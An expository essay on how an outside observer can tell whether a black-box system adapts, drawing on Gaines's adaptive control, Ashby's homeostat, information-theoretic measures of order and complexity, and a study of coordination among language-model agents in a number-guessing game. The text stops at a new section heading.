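# How an outside observer can tell whether a learned system adapts

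## What "adaptive" means and what an outside observer can see

Engineers, biologists and machine learning researchers call a system adaptive when its experience changes how it will respond in future. Someone who built the system can often tell whether it adapts by looking inside. An outside observer sees only its inputs and outputs, not its code, wiring or internal states. Engineers call a system known only in this way a black box.

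A thermostat switches a furnace on below 19 degrees and off above 21. Its output changes all day, but its rule stays the same. A spam filter that its operator retrains each night may deliver a message on Monday and block an identical one on Tuesday, because users marked similar messages as junk in between. A chatbot starts writing time derivatives with a dot after a message or two from a physicist who writes them that way, then returns to its usual notation in the next conversation. Most people would say that the filter adapts and the thermostat does not, and would hesitate over the chatbot.

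The hesitation is reasonable. A policy is a mapping from what a system receives to what it does. The chatbot may have changed its policy during the conversation, or it could just as well have followed one elaborate policy throughout that included "use the notation that the user uses". The transcript would be the same in both cases.

### Two levels of control

In *Adaptive Control Theory*, an encyclopaedia article on controllers that modify their own behaviour, Gaines (1969) considers a designer who has a set of policies. None performs well under all the conditions that the controller will meet, but at least one performs well under each condition. The designer can then build a device with two levels. The lower level receives inputs and produces outputs according to the current policy, and the upper level uses a selection rule to choose which policy the lower level follows.

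Selection can draw on two kinds of information. In open-loop adaptation, the upper level measures the environment, or the demands on the controller, and looks up the matching policy. A heating controller might use an outdoor thermometer to choose between a winter policy and a summer policy. If the thermometer is faulty, or the designer matched the wrong policy to the season, the controller cannot correct the error. In closed-loop adaptation, the upper level measures how well its present and past policies have performed, for instance how far the room temperature strayed from the target over the last day, and uses the result to select the next policy. Some closed-loop controllers change policy at random until one works, while others follow a definite rule based on earlier policies and their results. Gaines thought the two kinds of selection most powerful together, because measuring the environment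 allows a fast response to expected changes and measuring performance catches mistakes.

A purely open-loop controller and one that also measures its results look alike from outside as long as everything works, because both use the winter policy in winter. An observer could tell them apart by warming the outdoor thermometer with a lamp in January. The open-loop controller would switch to its summer policy and stay there while the house cooled, whereas the one that measured its results would eventually switch back.

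Whether open-loop selection counts as adaptation is debatable. Gaines reports a suggestion from 1963 that engineers should class such controllers as unusual but non-adaptive, since they get no feedback from their own performance. The suggestion has some merit, because a controller that picks one of two policies by outdoor temperature has the same inputs and outputs as a controller with a single policy that uses both indoor and outdoor temperature.

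### Adaptive with respect to what

That equivalence is general, and Gaines illustrated it with a simple servo, which drives a motor until its position matches a command, using a voltage that depends on the remaining error. Engineers ordinarily describe this as one fixed policy. But if "policy" means a fixed output voltage, the servo changes policy as the error shrinks, and so counts as an adaptive controller. Likewise, if "furnace on" and "furnace off" are two policies, a thermostat also counts as adaptive because it selects between them.

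The control theorist Lotfi Zadeh wrote in 1963 that "every system is adaptive with respect to" something, so what matters is what it is adaptive to. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) quotes his note and applies the point to a policy that assigns an action to each input. The policy is adaptive if any change of output counts as adaptation, but fixed if only a changed response to the same input counts. An earlier paper by Abel and others, *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023), contains a theorem that any agent can be viewed as switching between simpler behaviours according to its history.

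Whether a system adapts also depends on what counts as part of it. During the day, the spam filter applies a fixed set of word scores. The filter and the nightly retraining job together form a different system, which changes its policy.

Whether a controller adapts still has a definite answer once people agree on the set of policies and the standard of success. For Gaines, adaptation is a relation between a controller, the system it controls and a purpose that the designer or observer assigns. He blamed much of the early quarrelling over the word on engineers who had different policies or tasks in mind and never said so. The thermostat does not adapt relative to the set of rules "on below one temperature, off above another", because its two temperatures stay fixed at 19 and 21. The filter with its retraining job may well adapt if the policies are all possible sets of word scores and the standard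 is the share of junk blocked without loss of wanted mail. An observer could be wrong about whether it does.

### Four claims and the evidence for each

An observer who says that a system adapts might mean any of four things:

1. The output depends on the input.
2. The response to the same input has changed.
3. Experience caused the change.
4. The change improved performance.

**Dependence on input** is the weakest of these, and it can be measured using information theory. The entropy of a quantity is the average uncertainty about its value, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. A furnace that is on at half of all readings, in no predictable order, has an entropy of 1 bit per reading. One that is on at nine readings in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because the guess "on" is usually right.

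Mutual information is how much knowing one quantity lowers the entropy of another. Suppose the room is cold at half of all readings and the furnace is on exactly when the room is cold. An observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the furnace before looking at the thermometer and none afterwards, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If a sticky switch puts the furnace in the wrong state at one reading in ten, whatever the temperature, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain after looking and the mutual information falls to 0.53 bits.

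Mutual information is symmetric, so it doesn't separate the room's effect on the furnace from the furnace's effect on the room. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) use a directed version that they call plasticity. At each step, it counts only how much the observations so far improve a prediction of the current action, beyond what earlier actions already provide. An agent has zero plasticity if it always does the same thing or if its actions depend only on how long it has been running. Every agent also has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment, because its own actions determine what it will observe.

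Despite its name, plasticity does not measure whether a policy changes. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) develops a method for finding policies with high plasticity and runs it in a small simulated world with two states and two actions, where the maximum is 1 bit per step. The method reaches about 0.92 bits. In a search through the policies that look only at the current state, the most plastic was a fixed table that takes action 1 in state 0 and action 0 in state 1. A learning algorithm in a deterministic world, however, has a plasticity of zero.

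To detect **a changed response**, the observer has to present the same input at two or more different times and get different outputs. If the system is partly random, as a chatbot that samples its words is, the observer has to repeat the input enough times on each occasion to show that the frequencies of the outputs have shifted.

"The same input" also needs a definition. On a keypad lock with the code 7194, pressing 4 normally does nothing, but after 7, 1 and 9 it opens the door. The response to 4 has changed if the input is a single key press, but not if the input is the last four presses, and few people would say that the lock adapts. Similarly, the chatbot's reply to the latest message changes during a conversation, while its reply to the whole conversation so far may follow one rule throughout.

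Finding no change is less conclusive than finding one. Rats that explore a maze with no food in it can show little sign of learning until food appears, and then the earlier exploration helps them find it. An observer who tested them only before the food appeared would have missed this effect.

**Experience as the cause** is harder to establish, because responses change for many other reasons, such as a low battery, worn parts or new software from the supplier. Newborn babies close their hand around anything that touches the palm, and they lose this reflex as they grow. The loss counts as learning only if repeated touching caused it, but brain maturation alone might cause it.

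The observer needs a comparison in which only the experience differs. The textbook chapter *Predictive Learning and Human Potential* describes one with two groups of hungry rats in a maze. The experimenters treated the groups alike, except that one found food at the end. The unrewarded group's errors stayed close to chance while the rewarded group's fell steadily, so the food must have made the difference. An observer could run the same comparison with two copies of the spam filter by giving users' markings to only one.

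Judging **improvement** requires a standard of success, which is best chosen before looking at the results. Experience can make a system worse. For example, if users mark newsletters as junk because they cannot find the unsubscribe link, the spam filter will learn to block mail that other readers want.

Good performance does not show that a system has changed. Gaines points out that an animal may do well in two situations because it has one policy that suits both, or because it changes its policy when the situation changes. He calls a controller that handles every task from the start "just a very good, but static, controller".

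Gaines proposed a stricter test to rule out this case. The observer repeats a single task, and the controller counts as "really adaptive" to that task if it is unsatisfactory at least once but eventually becomes satisfactory and remains so. An engineer might feed the controller the same demand signal repeatedly, measure the average error in each cycle, and check whether it drops below a tolerance and stays there. Gaines also defined stronger grades of adaptation for controllers that face several tasks. Passing the single-task test gives evidence that the controller's response changed and improved, but it does not establish that the controller has a selection rule, since a new shoe that pinches for a week and then fits would also pass.

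### What the observer has to work with

How far an observer can get with these claims depends on the kind of access available.

The least informative kind of evidence is a passive record, a log of inputs and outputs that would have occurred anyway. It can show that the outputs depend on the inputs only if the inputs varied. In a room that is always cold, a working thermostat produces the same log as a furnace with its switch jammed on. The record may also never contain the same input twice, and when a response does change, other things have usually changed along with the system's experience.

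An observer who can choose the inputs freely can repeat any of them and can create situations that would not arise by themselves, such as a warm outdoor thermometer in January. But every test is itself an experience that may alter the system. A reset removes this problem by returning the system to its starting state. The observer can then give the system one history, test it, reset it, and try a different history. The observer can also give the different histories to identical copies side by side. This has an advantage over resets, because anything that changes in the surroundings during the experiment affects both copies equally.

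System identification is the engineering term for building a mathematical model of a system from records of its inputs and outputs. Suppose an observer tests a heating controller in rooms that are 1, 2 and 3 degrees too cold, and it supplies 2, 4 and 6 kilowatts of heat. The model "power equals twice the error" fits. A week later, the same three errors produce 3, 6 and 9 kilowatts, so the multiplier is now 3. The response has changed. The controller may have moved to a new policy, or it may have a single policy with a second input, perhaps the outdoor temperature, that the observer did not record. Recording the outdoor temperature and refitting the model would test that explanation, though other unrecorded inputs would remain possible.

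Sometimes more data of the same kind does not help. A model is identifiable if the data that the observer could in principle collect determine it uniquely. Suppose the observer can only watch, the room is always exactly 1 degree too cold, and the controller always supplies 2 kilowatts. The rules "twice the error", "the error plus one" and "always 2" then fit equally well, however long the observer watches. If the observer can choose the inputs, a single test with the room 3 degrees too cold separates the rules, because they predict 6, 4 and 2 kilowatts.

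Inferring which policy a system is using at one moment is easier than inferring the rule by which it selects policies. In the plasticity paper, Abel and colleagues describe a variant of their measure that comes closer to Gaines's upper level. The variant measures how much observations influence the agent's choice of policy from a finite set, rather than its actions. The mathematics is largely the same, but an outside observer cannot compute this quantity directly, because a log of inputs and outputs does not record policies. The observer has to propose a set of policies and infer from the outputs which one the agent was using at each step, and someone else can always propose a single larger policy that produces the same outputs.

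## Ashby's homeostat, a machine whose selection rule is known

W. Ross Ashby was a British psychiatrist who wanted to explain how a nervous system that obeys physics and chemistry can improve its behavior with experience. His standard example in *Design for a Brain* (1952) was a kitten in front of a fire. At first the kitten may walk almost into the flames, spit at them, or crouch and stalk them. Later it sits at a distance that keeps it comfortably warm. Ashby built the homeostat to show that a simple mechanism could produce this kind of change. Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* dates the machine to 1947. Ashby published the wiring diagram, so anyone can compare what the machine appears to do with what happens inside it.

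### How the machine works

The homeostat has four units, each with a pivoted magnet that can swing to either side of a central position. Each unit sends the other three an electric current proportional to how far its magnet has swung. In those units, the current passes through coils that push their magnets one way or the other. A movement of any magnet therefore changes the forces on the other three, and their movements change the forces on the first.

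Each connection has a direction (which way the current pushes) and a strength. With some combinations of directions and strengths, all four magnets settle at the centre and return there after a push. With others, a small displacement grows. For example, magnet 1 drives magnet 2 outwards, magnet 2 drives magnet 1 further out, and both swing away faster and faster.

An operator can set the connections by hand, in which case the homeostat is an ordinary machine with fixed controls. Alternatively, a stepping switch in each unit can set them. Each switch has 25 positions, and Ashby took the values for these positions from a published table of random numbers. The machine then works as follows:

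1. The magnets move under the present connections.
2. As long as every magnet stays within about 45 degrees of the centre, the switches stay where they are.
3. If a magnet swings further than that, its unit's switch moves to the next position, which changes the connections into that unit.
4. If the magnet is still too far out two or three seconds later, the switch moves again.

Each setting of the four switches is a policy, and steps 2 to 4 are the selection rule. There are 25 × 25 × 25 × 25 = 390,625 possible settings. The standard of success is that no magnet goes beyond its limit. Ashby used the term "essential variables" for the quantities that an animal must keep within limits to survive, such as its temperature. The machine's essential variables are the positions of its magnets.

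Ashby filled the switches with random values once, and each switch then goes through its positions in a fixed order. Because that order is unrelated to which settings work, the search is much like drawing settings at random. If a fraction *p* of the settings is stable and the draws are independent, the average number of trials is 1/*p*. With one stable setting in 10, the machine needs 10 trials on average, or 20 to 30 seconds. With one in 1,000, it needs 33 to 50 minutes. Single searches vary a lot. With one stable setting in 10, about one search in eight takes more than 20 trials. The real draws are only roughly independent, because when one switch moves, the other three may keep their positions.

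### Ashby's demonstrations

The simplest demonstration used a single unit that fed its output back into its own coil. Ashby pushed the magnet aside and it returned to the centre. He then reversed the connection, so the current pushed the magnet further out instead of back. The magnet crossed its limit, the switch moved one position, and the magnet came back. When he reversed the connection again, the next three switch positions failed to bring the magnet back, and the fourth succeeded.

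In a two-unit homeostat, Ashby manually reversed the effect of unit 1 on unit 2. Before the reversal, an upward movement of magnet 2 had moved magnet 1 up too. After the machine recovered, the same movement moved magnet 1 down. The stepping switch had reversed the effect of unit 2 on unit 1, which compensated for Ashby's change.

He also tried complications he had not thought of when he built the machine. In one test he joined two magnets with a light glass fibre so that they could only move together. The machine became unstable, searched, and settled on new connections. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again, because the new connections worked only with the fibre in place.

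In another experiment Ashby acted as a trainer. He moved magnet 1, and if magnet 2 did not move the opposite way, he "punished" the machine by forcing magnet 3 past its limit. The machine gave the wrong response in the first two tests, but magnet 2 moved the opposite way in the next three.

### What a spectator would infer

A switch moves when a magnet is too far out and stops when the magnet comes back. The next setting is no more likely to work than the last, and the machine keeps no record of the settings that failed. A spectator who saw only the magnets might say that the machine wants them in the middle, noticed the glass fibre, and learned what its trainer was after, but nothing in the mechanism corresponds to noticing the fibre or understanding the trainer.

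An observer could correctly make the more modest claims that the response to the same push changed, that the reversed connection caused the change, and that the new response was better. The homeostat also passes the single-task test that Gaines proposed, because it fails, then succeeds and keeps succeeding. Ashby credited it with rudimentary learning and memory.

Ashby contrasted the homeostat with an automatic pilot, which keeps an aeroplane level by moving the ailerons, the flaps that make the plane roll. Either device would keep the plane level if an engineer connected it correctly. If the engineer connected the ailerons in reverse, the automatic pilot would make every roll worse until the plane crashed. The homeostat would also make the roll worse at first, but it would start trying other settings once the roll passed a limit. An observer who saw only correctly wired planes could not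 tell the two devices apart.

Two further tests would show an observer how little the homeostat learns. A puppy becomes steadier on its legs day by day, whereas the homeostat fails completely until the trial on which it succeeds completely. And if the homeostat adapts to one environment, then to a second, and is then returned to the first, it usually takes as long to adapt as if it had never been there. An outside observer can run the second test on any system that returns to an earlier environment, and only needs to time how long it takes to adapt.

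Ashby thought that animals must also use the homeostat's method. He quoted the zoologist Herbert Jennings's description of *Stentor*, a single-celled pond creature that lives in a tube. When Jennings released a cloud of fine carmine grains over it, the creature at first carried on as normal. Then it bent aside, briefly reversed the current of water that was bringing the grains, and finally contracted into its tube. When it came out and met the grains again, it contracted at once, although the conditions outside were the same as at the beginning. Ashby inferred that there had been a lasting change inside the creature.

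That much follows if *Stentor* is a determinate system, meaning one whose present state fixes what it does next. His claim that it searches as the homeostat does also depends on assuming that it adapts by trial and error, with each trial merely different from the one before. The description doesn't support this assumption very well. *Stentor* usually goes through its reactions in the same order, and the later ones interrupt its feeding. A creature with a fixed list of reactions and some internal marker of its place on the list would behave the same way.

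### Can a machine reorganise itself?

When Ashby (1947) wrote *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System*, many people denied that a machine could be determinate and also spontaneously change its internal organisation. His answer relied on what he called step functions, variables that stay constant for a while and then jump to a new value. The positions of the homeostat's switches are an example.

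Suppose an observer records only the magnets. For an hour, a push on magnet 1 always sends magnet 2 up. Then the magnets swing out of control for a few seconds, and from then on the same push always sends magnet 2 down. Nothing in the magnets' present positions explains the difference, so the change looks spontaneous. A second observer who also records the four switch positions finds a single rule that covers the whole period.

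In symbols, let *x* stand for the positions of the magnets and *s* for the positions of the switches. At each step,

- the next *x* is *f*ₛ(*x*), where the switches determine which function *f*ₛ applies, and
- the next *s* is *h*(*x*, *s*), which equals *s* unless a magnet is past its limit.

The first observer sees one function *f*ₛ replace another, while the second sees a single unchanging function that takes the pair (*x*, *s*) to the next pair. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby concluded that those who spoke of determinism and those who spoke of spontaneous change could both be right, provided that the former meant all the variables and the latter meant only the visible ones.

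The same reasoning lets an outside observer infer something about the inside of a system. Ashby imagined a pharmacologist who finds that a drug slows a frog's heart in every test one day and speeds it up in every test the next morning. Some unrecorded variable must have had one constant value during the first set of tests and a different one during the second. The pharmacologist cannot tell from this what the variable is, or even whether it is inside the frog, unless the experiment shut out every outside influence overnight.

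Fifteen years later, *Principles of the self-organizing system* (Ashby, 1962) argued that no machine changes its own organisation. Cosma Shalizi's notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* summarises the argument. A system's organisation is the rule that takes its present state to its future state. If this rule seems to change with the system's state, the observer had the wrong rule, and the correct one includes that dependence and stays the same. If an outside input changes the rule, the system has not organised itself. If the observer redraws the boundary to include the source of the input, the larger system again has one unchanging rule. A machine can appear to organise itself only when a second machine acts on it. Ashby allowed that the first machine "can be self-organizing within the whole" that the two form (quoted in Berrisford, 2017, *More on self-organisation varieties*).

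In the homeostat, the first machine is the magnets with their current connections, and the second is the relays and stepping switches. The 1947 and 1962 papers agree about what such a device does but differ over whether to call it self-organisation. Both descriptions already appear in Ashby's journal for August 1941, where a "break" can be either an incident in the history of one machine or the point at which one machine ends and another begins.

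Given Ashby's definition of organisation, the 1962 argument is valid. But it applies to every determinate machine, including the automatic pilot, so it cannot explain why only one of the two devices recovers from reversed ailerons. It would also show that no determinate machine ever learns, because a rule that takes the machine's memory into account never changes. Shalizi objects that most people mean something else by self-organisation. Later researchers have tried to measure self-organisation as an increase in order.

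The narrower description is still useful in practice because the switches can stay in one position for as long as nothing upsets the machine, and during that time an observer can predict the four magnets from one another. An outside observer also could not write down the full rule, because it includes the random values in all 100 switch positions. In a lecture, Di Paolo (2006) described a system of this kind as a regulator for one type of disturbance that can reorganise itself to deal with another, and traced the ambiguity between the two descriptions to their different timescales. If the switches moved as often as the magnets did, the narrower description would have no stable behaviour to capture. An observer can check for stable behaviour by repeating the same push several times and seeing whether the response stays the same between one change and the next.

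### How long adaptation takes

Ashby knew that a random search can be too slow to be useful, and wrote that "success at the millionth trial is equivalent to failure". Suppose that each setting has a one in ten chance of being stable in any given environment, that these chances are independent, and that finding a stable setting for one environment takes a second on average. Finding one setting that is stable in three environments then takes 100 seconds on average, and finding one that is stable in twenty takes about 320 billion years.

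The number of parts matters in the same way. Ashby considered a system of 1,000 parts, each with a one in two chance of becoming stable in any second. The average time until all are stable depends on whether a part can stay stable while the others are still changing.

| Arrangement | Average time for 1,000 parts |
|---|---|
| All the parts must succeed in the same second | about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
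| The parts succeed one after another, and each keeps its success | about 33 minutes |
| The parts search at the same time, and each keeps its success | about 11 seconds |

The first figure is 2^1000 seconds. The second is 1,000 parts at an average of 2 seconds each. In the third case, a typical part also takes 2 seconds, but the slowest of the 1,000 takes about 11. Ashby gave 8 minutes and half a second for the second and third cases because he multiplied by one half where his formulas divide by it. The mistake doesn't affect his conclusion.

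The homeostat resembles the first arrangement because, when all its connections are in use, every unit affects every other and a change in one can upset the rest. In *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, Battle simulated the machine inside a robot and found that it took longer with more units. Ashby concluded that a brain could not be a very large homeostat and had to consist of parts independent enough to keep what they had already achieved.

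### Adaptation times as evidence

An observer who cannot see the switches can still time each recovery and, if parts can be added to the system, measure how the recovery time grows. A time that doubles with each added part suggests that all the parts have to succeed together, while one that grows in proportion to the number of parts suggests that they succeed one after another.

Recovery times can also show whether failures help the search. In a purely random search, the chance of success on the next trial is the same after 50 failures as after none. If the system avoids settings that have already failed, the chance rises as the search continues. To see the difference, the observer needs many recoveries from different starting points. Resetting the homeostat to the same state would not help, because it would try the same settings in the same order and take the same time to recover.

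It is much harder to judge from the recovery times how good the selection rule is. If one setting in ten is stable, a random search can recover in 25 seconds, even though trying all 390,625 settings would take the homeostat between 9 and 14 days. A cleverer rule could take the same 25 seconds when only one setting in a thousand is stable. Ashby could have measured the fraction of stable settings by turning the switches by hand. An outside observer can estimate it from the recovery times only by assuming that the search is random, which is what the observer is trying to find out.

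## Self-organisation in cellular automata and groups of language-model agents

Ashby argued in 1962 that no machine can change its own organisation, but researchers kept using "self-organising" to describe systems that become more ordered without anyone imposing the order. To apply the word in this sense, an observer has to measure order and find out where it came from.

### Order as redundancy

Heinz von Foerster (1960, reprinted 2003), an early researcher in cybernetics, measured order with a quantity from information theory called redundancy:

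R = 1 − H/Hmax

H is the entropy of the system's state, and Hmax is the highest entropy the system could have with the same states. R is 0 when all states are equally likely and 1 when the state is certain. Von Foerster called a system self-organising if R rises over time.

Suppose an observer photographs a fish tank at random times and notes which quarter of it the fish is in. In the first week the fish stays near the surface and divides its time equally between left and right. In the second week it spends 90% of its time on the left and uses both depths equally. The probabilities for top left, bottom left, top right and bottom right go from (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) to (0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05). Whether the fish has become more orderly depends on what the observer writes down:

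| What the observer records | Entropy in bits | Redundancy R |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter of the tank | 1 → 1.47 | 0.50 → 0.27 |
| Left or right | 1 → 0.47 | 0 → 0.53 |
| Top or bottom | 0 → 1 | 1 → 0 |

Pairing the quarters diagonally would show no change at all.

Gershenson and Heylighen (2003), in *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, made the same point with a similar four-state example and a simulated swarm. The swarm's members start scattered and motionless, then gather at different speeds, so the entropy of their positions falls while the entropy of their velocities rises. Gershenson and Heylighen concluded that self-organisation is a way of observing systems, not a class of systems. But as with adaptation, whether a system self-organises has a definite answer once people agree on how to describe the system. For example, anyone who records only left and right will find that the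 fish's redundancy rose.

R can also rise because Hmax rises. If the observer in the first week divides the fish's tank into 16 sections instead of four, Hmax goes from 2 to 4 bits. If the fish still visits only two sections, equally often, R goes from 0.5 to 0.75, although the fish has done nothing new. Von Foerster allowed a system to count as self-organising when it grows, provided that the new parts do not add to its entropy. This condition excludes sand pouring into a bucket, because the grains land in disorder. Ashby was stricter and counted only a fall in H, since Hmax changes only when someone redefines the system. He wrote this in a 1961 handout, which Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization* quotes.

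An observer cannot tell from redundancy where the order came from. The fish may have moved left because its owner put a heater there. Von Foerster described a box of lightweight cubes with magnetised faces that join into an elaborate structure when someone shakes the box. The shaking supplies energy but no pattern, so the structure depends on how the magnets attract and repel each other. An observer who compared only the positions before and after would find the same rise in redundancy if someone had arranged the cubes the same way by hand.

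A rise in R is also poor evidence of adaptation. An observer who looks at a running clock at a random time is equally likely to find the hands in any position, so R is 0. When the battery runs out, the hands stop and R rises to 1. Von Foerster said that a system that freezes into one state is "inadaptable", because that state may be the wrong one.

### Order as the information needed for prediction

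*Quantifying Self-Organization with Optimal Predictors* (Shalizi, Shalizi and Haslinger, 2004) proposes measuring organisation by how much an observer must know about a system's past to predict its future as well as possible. This amount, called statistical complexity, is low for both a stopped clock and a series of coin tosses. The paper rejects entropy as a measure because some magnetic materials have very low entropy at low temperatures but no discernible organisation, while living things are clearly organised even though they are thoroughly mixed at the molecular level.

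Consider three lamps that an observer checks once a second:

- The first is always on. The observer can predict it without knowing its history, so its complexity is 0.
- The second is on or off at random. Its history is no help, so its complexity is also 0.
- The third is never on twice in a row, and after an "off" it is equally likely to be on or off. The observer needs to know whether it is on now.

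For the third lamp, every history that ends in "off" leads to the same prediction. These histories form one causal state, and the histories that end in "on" form another. In general, two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. Statistical complexity is the entropy of the causal state. The third lamp is off two-thirds of the time, so its statistical complexity is about 0.92 bits.

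In a system spread over space, Shalizi and colleagues define causal states separately for each place. The relevant history of a place consists of everything near enough to have influenced it, and its relevant future consists of everything that it can influence. Since an observer does not know the causal states in advance, the researchers estimate them as follows:

1. List the local histories in the data in random order, and record how often each possible future followed each history.
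2. Put the first history in a group of its own.
3. Compare the next history with each existing group, using a statistical test. If its futures do not differ significantly from those of a group, add it to the first such group. Otherwise start a new group.
4. When all the histories are in groups, calculate the entropy of the groups' probabilities.

With enough data, the groups converge on the true causal states. The predictions determine which histories belong together, so the observer has less freedom than the observer of the fish had, but still chooses what to record and how finely.

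The researchers tested the measure on cyclic cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update their states by the same rule, which depends on the neighbouring cells. In this case each cell had one of four colours, arranged in a cycle. A cell moved to the next colour if at least T of its neighbours already had that colour, and otherwise stayed as it was. Each run started with random colours on a grid of 300 by 300 cells. The long-run pattern depended on T:

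| Threshold T | Long-run pattern | Rank in statistical complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cells cycle through the colours with little larger structure | 4 |
| 2 | Rotating spiral waves | 1 |
| 3 | Waves that form, collide and break up | 2 |
| 4 | Static blocks of solid colour | 3 |

Over 30 runs at each threshold, complexity started near zero, climbed and levelled off. The ranking of the thresholds matched what the researchers expected from looking at the patterns, and it also separated thresholds 1 and 4, which they could not rank by eye. *Quantifying Self-Organization in Cyclic Cellular Automata* (Shalizi and Shalizi) had already reported results in line with these expectations from a smaller test on grids of 100 by 100 cells. Agreement with intuition is modest validation, but it is hard to see what else could test a definition of organisation.

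Shalizi and colleagues count a rise in complexity as self-organisation only if outside agents did not cause all of it. The automata meet this condition because they have no inputs, but an outside observer usually cannot assume that about a system. A video screen playing a recording of the spiral waves would show the same rise in complexity as the automaton, though all the order comes from the recording. The researchers acknowledged that they had no method for dividing a rise in complexity between a system and a structured input. They suggested, among other things, replacing the input with random noise that has similar statistics and seeing how much the rise changes. The observer would have to control the input to do this.

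Statistical complexity does not show adaptation either. The cells follow the same rule throughout and have no standard of success to meet. Adaptation may even lower complexity. When the homeostat recovers from a disturbance, its magnets stop swinging and come to rest at the centre, where predicting their positions takes no information.

*Detecting Intelligence with an Unknown Objective*, a 2017 blog post, considers how to find adaptive systems in a huge run of the Game of Life, a cellular automaton whose cells are either live or dead. To count as adaptive, a system would have to learn from its surroundings and use what it learned to pursue some objective, which requires more than order. The observer knows neither the objective nor which cells belong to the system. The post proposes looking for patterns that gather, store and use scarce resources, because resources help with almost any objective.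 Similarly, an observer who doesn't know a car's destination can guess that it is taking a short route if it heads for the centre of town first. These signs could reveal effective behaviour, but they don't distinguish a driver who is learning the streets from one who has used the same map for ten years.

### A guessing game for language models

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for organisation in groups of language-model agents. In the main experiment, ten agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each chose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They could not see each other's guesses and did not know the size of the group.

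Suppose the target is 73. If all ten agents guess 7, the total is 70, which is too low. If they all move to 8, the total is 80, which is too high. Agents that respond identically can go back and forth indefinitely. The group succeeds if, for example, three agents guess 8 and seven guess 7, so the agents have to behave differently even though they all receive the same feedback.

Riedl compared three prompts, with 200 groups for each:

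- The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the middle of the remaining range.
- The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music.
- The theory-of-mind prompt added an instruction to consider what the others might guess and to complement them.

The groups' success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts, so any difference in organisation had to come from the pattern of guesses.

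### Measuring what the agents do together

Riedl's measures test for synergy, which is information that several parts of a system carry together but not separately. For example, suppose a staircase light has a switch at each end and is on when exactly one switch is up. If the switches are set independently and each is equally likely to be up or down, knowing the position of one gives no information about the light, but knowing both gives 1 bit.

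Partial information decomposition divides the information that two sources give about a target into four parts: one unique to each source, one common to both, called redundancy, and synergy. This redundancy is a different quantity from von Foerster's R. Mutual information provides only three equations for the four parts, so researchers have to add a definition. They often set redundancy equal to the information from the less informative source. Synergy is then the information from both sources together minus the information from the more informative one alone. Riedl used a related definition for the main results and this one as a check.

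The study used three main measures:

1. Pair synergy is the synergy in two agents' current guesses about their next two guesses. Riedl took the median over all pairs in a group.
2. The whole-minus-parts score starts with how much the group's current error reveals about its next error. It then subtracts what each agent's guess reveals about that error by itself.
3. Triplet information is how much three agents' guesses together reveal about the group's next error. Riedl again took the median.

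The whole-minus-parts score can mislead in both directions. If ten agents and the current error all carry the same 1 bit about the next error, the score is 1 − 10 = −9, even if there is also some synergy. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, add that a positive score is not evidence of synergy if the individual terms are close to zero. In that case, the score shows only that the group's error is predictable, as it would be if the total alternated between too high and too low.

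Estimates of information from short records also tend to be too high, because chance coincidences look like dependence. Riedl therefore compared each record with shuffled copies of itself. One method swapped guesses between agents within each round, which kept the total but erased who had made which guess. Another moved short blocks of rounds to other points in the game for all agents at once, which left each guess with its agent but broke up the sequence. To correct the scores, Riedl removed steady trends and subtracted the median score of the block-shuffled copies.

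| Result | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected whole-minus-parts score | Above zero | Above zero | Above zero, with weaker evidence |
| Groups with significant pair synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Corrected triplet information | About zero | About zero | Above zero |

Synergy was thus at least as strong in the groups that coordinated least as in the others. With the theory-of-mind prompt, the agents' guesses gave more information about where the group was heading, but the guesses of three agents together gave little more than those of the best two among them. More of these groups also had agents that differed consistently, with some regularly guessing higher than others, for example. Riedl concluded that the theory-of-mind prompt produced both shared direction and complementary roles. Neither synergy nor redundancy in the first ten rounds predicted success by itself,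 but groups with more of both did better.

The evidence comes from hundreds of groups taken together. Only about 3.5% of groups individually passed the whole-minus-parts test, at a significance level that 5% should reach by chance, so an observer of a single group would usually have learned nothing from the test. Results from other models varied. The smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, solved between 5.5% and 14% of its games depending on the prompt. Neither it nor Gemini 2.0 Flash passed the whole-minus-parts test when Riedl combined the evidence from all of each model's groups.

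### Coordination or a common cue

Agents that ignore each other will still move together in this game, because they all receive the feedback "too high" at the same time. Shuffling the rounds does not fully rule out shared feedback as the explanation, since it also destroys the sequence of feedback that the agents were following.

To address this problem, Riedl simulated agents that guessed the middle of the remaining range, so any pattern in their guesses comes from the feedback alone. After subtracting this baseline and sorting the guesses into three levels instead of the usual two, Riedl found pair synergy only with the theory-of-mind prompt. But when Riedl kept the three levels and removed a steady trend instead of the simulated behaviour, the plain and persona groups passed and the theory-of-mind groups failed. Riedl attributes the failure to sparse data, which is plausible, but the conclusion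 still depends on analysis choices that the data do not settle.

Synergy can also come entirely from outside the group. Suppose an operator tosses a coin to decide whether agent 1 guesses high or low. The operator then has agent 2 make the same guess as agent 1 if the next total will be high, and the opposite guess if it will be low. If high and low totals are equally likely, neither agent's guess alone predicts the total, but the two together predict it perfectly. The record contains one bit of synergy, although the agents don't influence each other.

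Riedl and Rosas advise researchers to rule out shared cues and to test causes by experiment. Riedl did this by assigning prompts at random, which showed that the prompt changed the coordination. Some of the order therefore came from outside, since Riedl told the agents to complement each other. But the prompt did not specify which agents should guess high, so the group could still have settled that itself. An observer who controlled the feedback could also give one group the sequence of "too high" and "too low" from another group's game. The agents would then receive a realistic cue but could no longer affect each other, so any remaining synergy would have to come from how they respond to the cue.

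### Whether the groups adapt

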